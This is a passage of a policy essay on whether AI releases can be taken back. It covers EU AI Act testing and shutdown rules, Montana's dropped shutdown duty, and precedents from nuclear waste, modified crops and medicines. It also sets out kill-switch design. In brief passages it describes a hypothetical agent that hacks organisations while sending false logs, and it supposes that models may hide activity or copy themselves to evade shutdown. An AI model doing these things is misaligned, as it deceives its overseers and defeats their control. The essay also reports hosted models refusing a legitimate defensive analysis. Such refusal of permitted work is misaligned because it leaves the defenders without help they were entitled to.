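The condition applies to the system's outputs and does not mention their consequences. Suppose the Finnish company from the earlier example tests its recruitment system with an employer in Riga. If the recruiters see the system's ranking only after drawing up their own shortlist, they can easily disregard it. If they use the ranking to reject people and then fill the job, they can still correct it in the database, but the rejected applicants can no longer get the job. The Act does not define "effectively". An authority should probably interpret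 it as excluding the second use, because otherwise almost any output would count as reversible.

The company must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. An overworked authority could therefore let a test begin before anyone has checked whether the outputs are reversible. The authority can still inspect the test later without warning.

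A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. In law enforcement, where asking for consent might make a test impossible, the test must not negatively affect the people involved, which is a stricter condition than reversibility. The company is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if a serious incident ends the test. Article 93 has no such rule for general-purpose models.

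The reversibility condition has a narrow scope, but it applies even to tests in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which authorities supervise the development of new systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Supervision of testing in real world conditions by market surveillance authorities*, authorities can waive only the time limit and the specific protection for vulnerable groups in these tests.

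In July 2026, however, the Digital Omnibus let member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft under a separate set of rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the one on reversibility. The European Union gives no reason for the omission in the recital on these tests. The likely reason is that nobody can undo a car's move into traffic, so the condition would have prohibited the tests altogether. The result is still uncomfortable, because the condition applies to software that ranks job applicants but not to machines that can kill people. These tests rely instead on vehicle safety law and the duty to suspend a test after a serious incident.

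Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Few companies have much reason to ask for permission to test under it yet, because they can still sell a product such as a recruitment system without meeting most of the high-risk rules.

### Overriding and stopping a system in use

A weaker rule applies after release. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Because of the "or", a hospital's software probably complies if a nurse can cross out a wrong dose before a letter goes out, even if nobody can retrieve the letters already sent. The overseers' abilities also need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

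Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This last phrase is useful, and SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act have no equivalent. If an AI system controls the chemicals in a water treatment plant, stopping it in the middle of a dose might be more dangerous than letting it finish, so the provider has to work out beforehand which pumps should keep running after a stop.

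The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This gives them a chance to catch a mistake before it leads to a wrongful arrest, though it does not make such an arrest reversible. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities, whose mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

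Article 14, like most of the high-risk rules, does not apply yet. Once it does, it will apply for as long as a system is in use, and for most listed uses the provider will assess its own compliance.

### Montana's abandoned shutdown duty

Montana came close to requiring that people be able to take back control of infrastructure from an AI system. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, applied to critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled in whole or in part. Whoever used the system would have had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for running the facility without it. In this respect the bill was better than SB 1047, whose clause on disruption it closely resembled, because switching off an AI system that runs a power station achieves little if nobody left on the staff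 knows how to run the station.

An amendment published by the Montana Legislature shows that the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, asked to replace "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes this as a softening of the rules, but the change removed the shutdown duty altogether.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the version that became law, requires only a reasonable policy that considers a recognised standard, which the user of the system writes "after deploying the system". The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), sets no deadline and names no authority to check the policy. An electricity company could comply with a policy that did not mention switching the AI off. The Act also covers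 fewer systems than the bill did. It applies only to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define.

The rest of the Act may make a future shutdown duty harder to justify. It requires government restrictions on the private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The bill's examples of such an interest included ensuring that people could shut down AI in critical infrastructure, but the final Act replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The examples are not exhaustive, and the legislature could pass a new law, but Montana's Act is a poor precedent for a shutdown requirement.

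### Precedents outside AI

Three fields of law older than AI law already regulate activities that are hard to undo. They protect different things, and only the nuclear rules require that the material can be retrieved.

| | Nuclear waste, US | Nuclear waste, France | Modified crops, EU | Accelerated approval of medicines, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must remain possible | Retrieving any or all of the waste | Changing the plan, including by retrieving waste | Stopping further sales; not recovering every plant | Ending the approval |
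| For how long | Retrieval can begin up to 50 years after the first waste goes in | At least 100 years | Each consent lasts up to 10 years | Until further trials confirm the benefit |
| Who has to prove what | The operator, that its design allows retrieval | The operator, partly by retrieving waste in tests | The applicant, that the risks are acceptable | The manufacturer, that the drug works |
| Who pays | Users of nuclear electricity, through a fee that the government stopped collecting in 2014 | The companies and bodies that produce the waste | The applicant, for assessment and monitoring | The manufacturer for the trials; patients and insurers for the drug |

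### Nuclear waste

The simpler of the two nuclear examples, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance objectives for the geologic repository operations area through permanent closure*, covers the repository once planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The repository's designers had to "preserve the option of waste retrieval" while waste was going in and until regulators had reviewed the results of a monitoring programme. Retrieval had to be possible on a reasonable schedule, which the rule defines as about the time needed to build and fill the repository. If that took 30 years, an operator could start removing waste in year 50 and finish in year 80.

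The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule for Yucca Mountain requires a repository designed so that waste can be retrieved for 50 years, but it does not guarantee that the waste will stay retrievable that long. The NRC can set a different period or let the operator close the repository early. It has the same 50-year rule for other repositories. Nobody has tested either rule at a real site of this kind, because the government abandoned Yucca Mountain before any waste went in.

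France's law is more ambitious. Laponche (2024), in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ*, traces reversibility to an official commission of the early 1980s and describes it as future generations' ability to reverse the decision to bury the waste, and so recover it. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d’une installation de stockage* (2016) defines it more loosely, as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository or to reconsider earlier choices. This includes retrieving waste, but only in ways and for a period "consistent with" the strategy for operating and closing the site. The law therefore does not clearly require every package to be retrievable for the full 100 years, although its critics often assume it does.

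The most useful part of the French law is its sequence of permissions:

1. The government authorises construction by decree and sets the period of reversibility, which must be at least 100 years.
2. The first operating licence covers only a pilot phase. All the waste must remain easily retrievable, and the operator must carry out retrieval tests.
3. The operator reports the results. The nuclear safety authority, a national evaluation commission and local governments give their opinions, and a parliamentary office assesses the report.
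4. The government introduces a bill that adapts the conditions of reversibility.
5. The safety authority may then license full operation, but only if the site guarantees reversibility as the law requires.
6. Reviews take place at least every five years, and only a new law can authorise final closure.

Under this sequence, the project stops if Parliament does not act, because full operation requires a vote in favour of continuing after the pilot phase (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023*, 2023). By contrast, under most of the AI laws above, a model stays in use unless an authority acts to stop it.

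The Constitutional Council heard a challenge to the law from environmental groups, unions and individuals. It accepted that burying such waste could cause serious and lasting damage to the environment. It held that legislators who take that kind of risk must not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs, and must preserve those generations' freedom of choice. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards, including reversibility, the pilot phase and the vote on closure.

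Reversibility is in some tension with the purpose of deep burial, which is to keep waste safe after people have stopped looking after it. The most radioactive waste stays dangerous for up to several hundred thousand years, so burial is meant to be permanent and reversibility is a temporary stage. Its main value is that it lets later generations, who will know more about the rock, the waste and the alternatives, decide whether to close the site.

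The government has not yet authorised construction of the project, known as Cigéo, and the first waste would arrive in 2050 at the earliest. A public inquiry ended in July 2026 after 3,166 contributions, and its commissioners gave a favourable opinion with two reservations (nuclear-news, *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations*, 2026). They want stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility (Yaktu, *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création*, 2026). The state now puts the cost at €33.36 billion.

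It is doubtful that retrieval would work. An official inquiry quoted in Bure en Retz's *EXTRAIT RAPPORT COMMISSION SURETE NUCLEAIRE* concluded that reversibility seemed possible only in the first decades of operation. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement told the inquiry that recovering the packages was technically unthinkable. The federation opposes the project, but France's experience with chemical waste also gives reason for doubt. From 1999 a company put about 44,000 tonnes of hazardous chemical waste into a former potash mine at Wittelsheim in Alsace, under a permit that included a promise of reversibility. A fire in 2002 ended deliveries, and nobody kept retrieval practical. After years of argument and the removal of a small part of the waste, the state decided to seal the rest in permanently despite that promise, partly because the mine was closing in on it and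 removal had become more dangerous.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops, like open-weight models, can multiply after release. According to the preamble of the EU's Directive 2001/18, the effects of releasing modified organisms "may be irreversible". The directive controls how quickly a release can grow, but it does not require applicants to prove that they could recover every plant.

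Under the directive's step-by-step principle, a developer moves from the laboratory or greenhouse to small field trials and then to commercial sale, and may take each step only if the results of the previous one suggest that it is safe. National authorities review each application for a field trial, which must include a risk assessment, a monitoring plan, and methods for cleaning up the site and dealing with emergencies. The first consent for commercial sale lasts no more than ten years, and its holder must monitor the crop and report the results. A member state with new evidence of a risk can provisionally ban the crop.

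The time limit has been weak in practice, because EU law extends an approval while an application for renewal is pending. The EU approved MON 810, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain, in 1998. Its producer applied for renewal in 2007, and more than fifteen years later the EU had still not decided whether to renew the approval for cultivation, so farmers could keep planting it.

Oilseed rape shows how hard it is to remove a crop completely. In 2007 the Commission ordered several genetically modified types off the market after their producer had stopped selling them, and allowed five years for the remaining traces to disappear from harvests. It had to extend that period twice, to the end of 2019. In 2008 Tina D'Hertefeldt and two colleagues reported similar persistence in a Swedish field. They tested 38 rape seedlings there ten years after a trial of herbicide-tolerant rape, and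 15 still carried the modification, although the farmers had followed the recommendations for removing such plants.

This shows that a withdrawal stops sales quickly but may take a decade or more to remove the organism, though it does not show that the oilseed rape did serious damage. Other people may also bear the costs of this persistence. An organic farmer whose harvest contains traces of a neighbour's modified crop must rely mainly on national law for compensation, because the directive provides none.

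### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses on weaker evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, if that evidence is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run further trials, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if they do not confirm the benefit.

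For a long time the FDA could withdraw such approvals only slowly. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births. By 2019 a large trial had found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer objected, and the agency held a hearing two years later. The approval ended in April 2023, about four years after the trial's results. Manufacturers also had little reason to hurry with a trial that could lead to their product's withdrawal. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2022 that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue.

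In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and required manufacturers to report on the trial's progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the full hearing on withdrawing a drug's approval with a shorter procedure. The company receives the reasons for the proposed withdrawal, can meet the head of the agency or a delegate, and can appeal in writing. The public can also comment.

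The first drug withdrawn under the new procedure was Pepaxto, a blood cancer treatment whose follow-up trial had suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. The withdrawal took under eight months, from July 2023 to February 2024, compared with thirty months for Makena. It was an easy test, because the company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the US in 2021. Requiring the follow-up trial to start before approval was probably a more important reform than the faster procedure, because withdrawal can't begin until the evidence exists.

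The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it can't undo the treatment patients have already received. Patients who took an ineffective drug may have missed the chance to try a better one. The FDA grants accelerated approval despite this risk because the patients are seriously ill, and some could also die while waiting several more years for full evidence. This argument is much weaker for a product whose users have good alternatives.

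### Where the comparisons with AI hold and where they fail

The nuclear rules are a good guide to preparing for the shutdown of a hosted model. France requires an operator to take waste back out during the pilot phase, and an AI law could require a developer to switch off a real service before expanding it. Both also require an alternative, since retrieved waste has to go into another store and a hospital that loses its letter-writing software needs an older version or enough nurses to write the letters.

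The comparison fails for published weights. Waste packages are heavy, the operator can count them, and taking one out of the rock leaves no copy behind. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in a few hours at almost no cost, so once strangers had downloaded them, the developer could not pass a French-style retrieval test at any price.

Medicines resemble hosted models in that ending supply soon ends use. Patients run out of pills, and users of a hosted model depend on the developer's computers for every new answer. Model weights do not run out, so people who already have a copy could keep using it after supply ended. The 2022 reform shows how a regulator can make early release conditional on the company continuing to produce evidence. But a drug trial tests one drug for one illness, and researchers usually know beforehand which result would count as failure. A general-purpose model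 has thousands of uses and may change several times a year, so a four-year trial would describe a product that no longer existed.

Genetically modified crops are the best comparison for open weights, since withdrawing either one stops the original supplier but not the copies. Weights are easier to contain in some ways, because somebody ordinarily has to choose to copy and run them, while crops can pollinate a neighbour's field. An old model may also fall out of use once better ones are free. But seeds spread slowly, depend on soil and climate, and grow into plants that an inspector can find and test. Weights can reach every continent on the day of their release and then run in places inspectors won't check.

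Copying also undermines the step-by-step principle. A developer can offer a hosted model to a hundred testers, then to ten thousand customers, and stop if something goes wrong. The steps are much less distinct when a developer releases the weights. It could give them to a hundred trusted laboratories under contract, but if one laboratory leaks the file, the contracts with the other 99 can't stop it from spreading. Once the weights are on a public website, the developer can no longer learn from a small release before making a larger one.

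## Could a law allow only releases that can be taken back?

A reversibility condition would let a developer supply a model only if somebody could later stop people from using it. Developers of hosted models could meet it with some work. Developers of open-weight models could not, so for them the condition would amount to a ban. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Some serious harms appear only after release.
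2. The ability to take a model back lets society act on what it learns from those harms.
3. Lawmakers can define reversibility, and inspectors can check it.
4. The cost of the condition is in proportion to its benefits.
5. Whoever has the power to take a model back will use it well.

There is a good case for applying such a law to hosted models, though it depends heavily on officials using the power well. The case for applying it to open weights holds only for the most dangerous models, and it weakens once someone else has published a similar model.

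### Harms that appear only after release

Small trials often miss rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a case, while a service with ten million users would produce about a hundred. Other harms depend on how people adapt. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, mentions a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but has broader effects on behaviour once in general use. A model can also become more dangerous after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that later improvements can raise a system's abilities well above what the first safety tests found.

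The obvious objection is that companies should test more and release later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, regardless of how many people use it. If so, delaying release is an easy way to learn about them. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, which requires people to use the technology.

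AI companies need to learn about their models both before and after release. A laboratory can test whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and the company should find out before anyone outside can use the model. But the company can't learn whether patients will come to trust the model over their doctors until patients use it. A reversibility condition should therefore supplement tests before release rather than replace them.

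### What the ability to take a model back is worth

The underlying idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when development is permanent and the value of the untouched land is uncertain. They showed that if people will learn more about that value later, leaving the land alone for now has extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk. The OECD, which also credits Henry's work from the same year, calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

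Suppose releasing a model earns 10 now. Later, it brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 1,500 with probability 0.1. Never releasing it is worth 0.

| What happens | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release, with no way back | 10 + 90 − 150 | −50 |
| Release; withdrawal avoids a third of the loss | 10 + 90 − 100 | 0 |
| Release; withdrawal avoids half of the loss | 10 + 90 − 75 | 25 |
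| Release; withdrawal avoids the whole loss | 10 + 90 | 100 |
| Wait for tests that settle the question, then release only if safe | 90 | 90 |

If tests can show whether the model is harmful, waiting is nearly as good as a perfectly reversible release. But if only real use can reveal the harm, waiting achieves nothing, and the developer must choose between no release, worth 0, and a release whose value depends on how much of the loss the developer could avoid by withdrawing the model. A perfect ability to withdraw the model is worth 100 in this example, because without it the best choice is not to release.

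The break-even point, where withdrawal avoids a third of the loss, is easier to reach for some harms than for others. If the loss would build up evenly over a year, officials have eight months to notice it, decide what to do and stop the model. If the whole loss comes on one day, withdrawing the model afterward avoids none of it. Withdrawal suits harms that accumulate, such as those from bad medical advice or discrimination. It does little once a model has given one person a workable design for a biological weapon, which is a reason to test for that ability before release.

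Gans reaches a similar result with a two-period model. Using the technology everywhere brings a benefit *b* in each period, but if the technology is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability of harm is µ, and the second period has weight δ. Full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If a regulator can then withdraw it, starting at full scale is worth *b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b*, which is the first period's benefit minus the expected damage, plus the second period's benefit if the technology is harmless.

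With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who could learn nothing should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible and the regulator learns from it whether the technology is harmful, the limit rises to 39 percent. (The formula for this limit in the 2024 draft has a minus sign where the draft's own calculation gives a plus.) If adoption is permanent, the regulator should start at full scale only below 15 percent, and should start more cautiously when the risk is somewhat higher.

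Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, some of which may be unable to return to the old technology after a disaster. In their model, a sector that could certainly switch back should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Where sectors might be stuck, gradual adoption is best, and it may help for a government to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors at first. They also find that if the possible damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

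All these calculations require a probability of disaster, which nobody knows for a new frontier model. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this sacrifice as a premium for keeping flexibility while regulators learn more. The principle is sensible but does not by itself determine how large the premium should be. Refusing a release can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies because a useful diagnostic model was unavailable.

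Courts could instead make companies pay for harm afterwards. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to build a good shutdown switch without being told to. Liability works less well for very large losses. A start-up worth 50 that causes a loss of 1,500 goes bankrupt, and its victims bear most of the loss. Liability can deal with most ordinary harms, but a reversibility condition makes more sense where the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

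### Defining reversibility and checking it

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A law that required every effect of a model to be reversible would forbid the hospital's discharge software and most other useful products. A workable law has to apply the condition to the supply of the model, not to all the effects of its use.

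A law that allows only releases that can be taken back would need numerical standards for doing so. It might require a developer to stop 99.9 percent of requests within an hour of a shutdown order, on every cloud service that offers the model, and to restore the previous version within a day. The right figures would differ between products, but without any, a company and an inspector could disagree indefinitely about whether the shutdown mechanism works.

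*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies as choosing between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes that are harder to undo. The paper suggests that regulators could certify or subsidise "modular rollback", which lets a company undo one change without disturbing the rest of its product. An inspector would have to time a rollback, see which other services failed during it, and check the logs to confirm that the old version was running. Buhai also predicts that companies publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. Nobody has tested this with data, but it is a reason for inspectors to have their own access.

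A modern AI service has many possible switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes options ranging from disconnecting a single chip to cutting off a whole data centre or blocking network addresses. Different companies may control these switches, so a useful certificate would list who can operate each one and how to reach them at any hour.

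Licensed copies are a harder problem. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for hacking and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending the firm false logs. The original developer controls neither the agent nor the machines, so a certificate for the developer's own service would be accurate but no help in stopping the agent. To cover this, the law would have to let developers license weights only to customers with their own certified switch. Inspectors should also test switches on the assumption that a model may hide its activity or copy itself elsewhere.

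Published weights cannot be taken back, however a law defines recall. A developer could instead distribute encrypted weights that run only on chips that check a licence online, and a law might count that release as recallable. But it would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense, and anyone who broke the encryption would have a permanent copy.

### What the condition would cost

Many people download a model because nobody can take it away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists privacy, independent audits, competition, local control and resilience among the benefits of broader access. Cost also matters, and Meta reported that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the price of using GPT-4o.

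The response to the Hugging Face attack illustrates these benefits. According to Commey, the company's security team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the evidence as an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence in-house. One incident can't show how often this happens, but defenders who depend on hosted models may lose access to them while responding to an attack.

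In the earlier example, if withdrawal could avoid half the loss from a hosted release, an open release would need a possible gain of 183 instead of 100 to match it. If withdrawal could avoid the whole loss, the gain would have to be 267. For a model whose worst outcome is a loss of 15, a gain of less than 102 would be enough in either case. Most models are probably this harmless, so applying the condition to every model would do far more harm than good.

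Models from abroad weaken the case further. If they would cause a third of the loss anyway, the permanent release in the example is responsible only for the other two thirds and breaks even. They might also supply some of the gain, which would count against the release. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. A limit on one country's open releases may therefore delay a dangerous ability by only about half a year.

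Commey mainly asks whom this delay affects. A well-funded attacker can steal weights, use a foreign model or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while a small hospital's IT department usually can't. In the paper's baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, an open release would have raised the attackers' chance of having the ability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Casual criminals, who have few other routes, would gain the most. These figures are assumptions, and each of the four release policies Commey compares, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, is the best choice under some set of assumptions. The figures still show that a regulator should ask who would be delayed before assuming that a restriction helps defenders.

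The foreign-model problem also affects hosted systems. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the objection that AI from the United States would overwhelm the country anyway. This objection is weak for a faulty chatbot, because Britain could still order a foreign company to stop serving British customers. It is much stronger for a foreign model that attacks British networks from abroad. A release condition also cannot control stolen copies.

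Dependence can also make a release irreversible, though more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools use language models, it may be impossible to go back, even if the models clearly harm learning. A hosted model that is easy to withdraw at first can become practically impossible to withdraw five years later, after its customers have dismissed the people who used to do the work. The US government seems to recognise this danger for itself. Commey reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling the AI in their mission systems. Other organisations that depend on AI, such as hospitals, might reasonably want the same protection.

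### Using the power well

Officials can make two opposite mistakes: withdrawing a harmless model or leaving a harmful one in use. Suppose withdrawal avoids half the loss in the earlier example, making a release worth 25. If officials also withdraw more than about 28 percent of harmless models before those models produce their gain, the value of a release becomes negative. A regulator that is good at stopping harmful models can therefore still make the arrangement worthless by withdrawing too many harmless ones.

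Leaving a harmful model in use may be the more common mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms can adopt a technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and the same incentive would make them slow to withdraw it. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown may fail because people can't agree quickly enough that it is necessary. An official who turns off a popular service will hear from its users within minutes, but the people protected by the shutdown may never know that it helped them.

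Deliberate abuse is a greater worry. If every important model had a certified switch, a government could threaten to use it against a company that criticised its policies or refused a military contract. The threat might work without a formal order, in which case no court would review it. Anthropic's promises after the June 2026 suspension show how much bargaining power a shutdown can give officials, even if they act in good faith.

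The best protection is to separate the duty to have an off switch from the power to order its use. The law could require a switch for many models but allow orders only on listed grounds and only if a judge quickly confirms them. Officials should also have to publish each order once the emergency has passed. Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials identify the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident, and a judge could ask for that finding in writing.

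### Limits in American and European law

US courts have not settled whether publishing model weights is speech under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants they refused had no real way to challenge the decision in court. The court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

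A limit on publishing weights would be most likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it depended on a measured dangerous ability rather than the opinions a model expresses, and if officials had to decide quickly and defend their decision in court. The government could argue that weights are less like speech than source code is, since hardly anyone learns anything by reading billions of numbers. Developers could reply that researchers study weights and publish what they find.

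Shutting down a hosted model also stops people from receiving its answers, but it is unclear whether those answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A law that only requires a working shutdown switch restricts speech very little.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to hear a company before taking away something valuable, but the government can act first in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining at once, because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A short shutdown order with a quick hearing would probably pass the same test. A court would be more likely to strike down an order of unlimited length, particularly if the company never saw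 the evidence.

The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property. A temporary shutdown would seldom count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically one. A condition that applies before release is even easier to defend, because the company knows about it when it decides to invest. A law that ordered people to delete copies they had lawfully downloaded would be much harder to defend and nearly impossible to enforce.

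The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, expression and the freedom to run a business, but lawmakers can limit these rights if the limit is proportionate. A limit is proportionate only if it serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work equally well, and the burden is not excessive. A ban on all open-weight models would almost certainly fail this test, because it would cover small translation models that endanger nobody.

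A narrower ban could survive even if scientists disagreed about the danger. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although it was uncertain whether the drug made infections in people harder to treat. The court also held that such a measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. For AI, this suggests that the EU would need test results showing a dangerous ability, and that computing power alone would be a weak basis for a permanent ban. Computing power could still serve as a first filter if developers could present evidence to rebut the presumption of danger. The EU itself would probably have to impose the ban, because the AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems.

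### Six ways to write the rule

Lawmakers could write a reversibility condition in several ways, and the best choice depends on the product.

| Rule | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable model | Agent running part of a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified shutdown capability | Works | No developer could qualify | Works if the agent can stop safely |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Works, with brief interruptions | Impossible after publication | Works, and tests the staff as well |
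| Staged release | Finds common harms, misses rare ones | Useful only before publication | Works well |
| Time-limited authorisation | Works if expiry really ends supply | Stops the publisher but not the copies | Works if a replacement is ready |
| Required fallback for critical users | Needed by a few customers | Less urgent, since users keep their copies | Essential |
| Limit on open weights above a threshold | No effect | Prevents the irreversible step | Matters only if the agent uses such weights |

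Requiring a *certified shutdown capability* is the simplest rule for a chatbot, but the certificate covers the service only as it was on the day of the inspection. A company that later adds a cloud partner or a new group of licensed customers may no longer be able to stop everything, so the certificate should lapse after any major change. For the grid agent, the inspector has to examine the grid as well as the software to make sure the agent can stop safely.

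A rehearsed shutdown reveals problems that an inspector reading documents would miss. A chatbot company could switch off one region for ten minutes at night and see which customers' products fail. Some customers would object, and a hospital should get notice and an exemption if it has no substitute yet. Grid operators could take over from the agent for an hour when demand is low. This would show whether they still know how to run the grid themselves, which is probably more useful than another test of the switch. A rehearsal carries some risk, so it should start with a small part of the system.

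*Staged release* would widen a model's use step by step, as the EU does with genetically modified crops. The grid agent could begin by giving advice that engineers are free to ignore, then control one district, and later a region. A chatbot could go from a thousand users to a million, though the early stages would usually miss rare harms.

A developer of open weights can offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Commey considers a version in which selected defenders get the model early. Their head start is useful only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders need six months on average and attackers need 1.05 years, as before, Commey's model gives a six-month head start about a 52 percent chance of success and an eleven-day head start about 6 percent. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model,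 launched as a hosted service in July 2026, eleven days before its weights were published. A short hosted phase is therefore little use unless the law also specifies what the developer must learn from it.

A *time-limited authorisation* puts the burden on the developer, because supply ends unless somebody renews it. A regulator with too few staff might renew everything automatically, or let old permissions run on while applications wait, as the EU did with its genetically modified maize. But under a strict expiry, customers could lose a harmless chatbot because an official was late. A reasonable compromise would let existing customers continue for a short fixed period but stop new sales. For the grid agent, renewal could coincide with the operator's ordinary safety inspections.

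*Required fallbacks* oblige critical services that use a model to have a substitute ready. Without a substitute, a regulator may be able to shut the model down but be afraid to do it. Commey suggests that critical operators keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted services refuse. That model could also serve as a fallback after a shutdown, provided it doesn't have the fault that led to the shutdown. If a hospital's reserve system is an older version of the same model, both may give the same wrong dose. A reserve on the hospital's own computers is also a copy that the developer can't stop remotely. This is acceptable because the authorities know where it is and can order the hospital to turn it off. Ordinary chatbot users can wait or switch to another chatbot, so it would make no sense to put this duty on them.

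Of the six rules, only a *limit on open weights above a threshold* directly addresses an irreversible release. The threshold is hard to set. Computing power is easy to measure but, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047, a poor guide to danger. Dangerous ability is a better criterion but harder to test. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publishing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, but it accepts that open weights have clear benefits and calls for a cost-benefit analysis of each case. That is a sensible place to begin, because the possible loss is enormous and withdrawing the model could not undo it.

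Even this rule needs an exception when a comparable model is already public, because forbidding a second one would deprive its users of some benefit and protect hardly anyone. Commey makes the related point that two equally capable models may need different treatment if attackers can already get a substitute for one of them. Unfortunately, the exception means that one careless publisher abroad could free everyone else from the limit. But the limit would have lost most of its purpose by then, and a regulator could still check whether the new model was cheaper to run or easier to misuse.

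An authority may also be able to restrict use of the largest models after they are published. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model, so many users would have to rent machines. The authority could order cloud companies in its own country to stop running a banned model, which would make the remaining copies harder to use. This becomes less effective as chips improve and people make smaller versions of the model.

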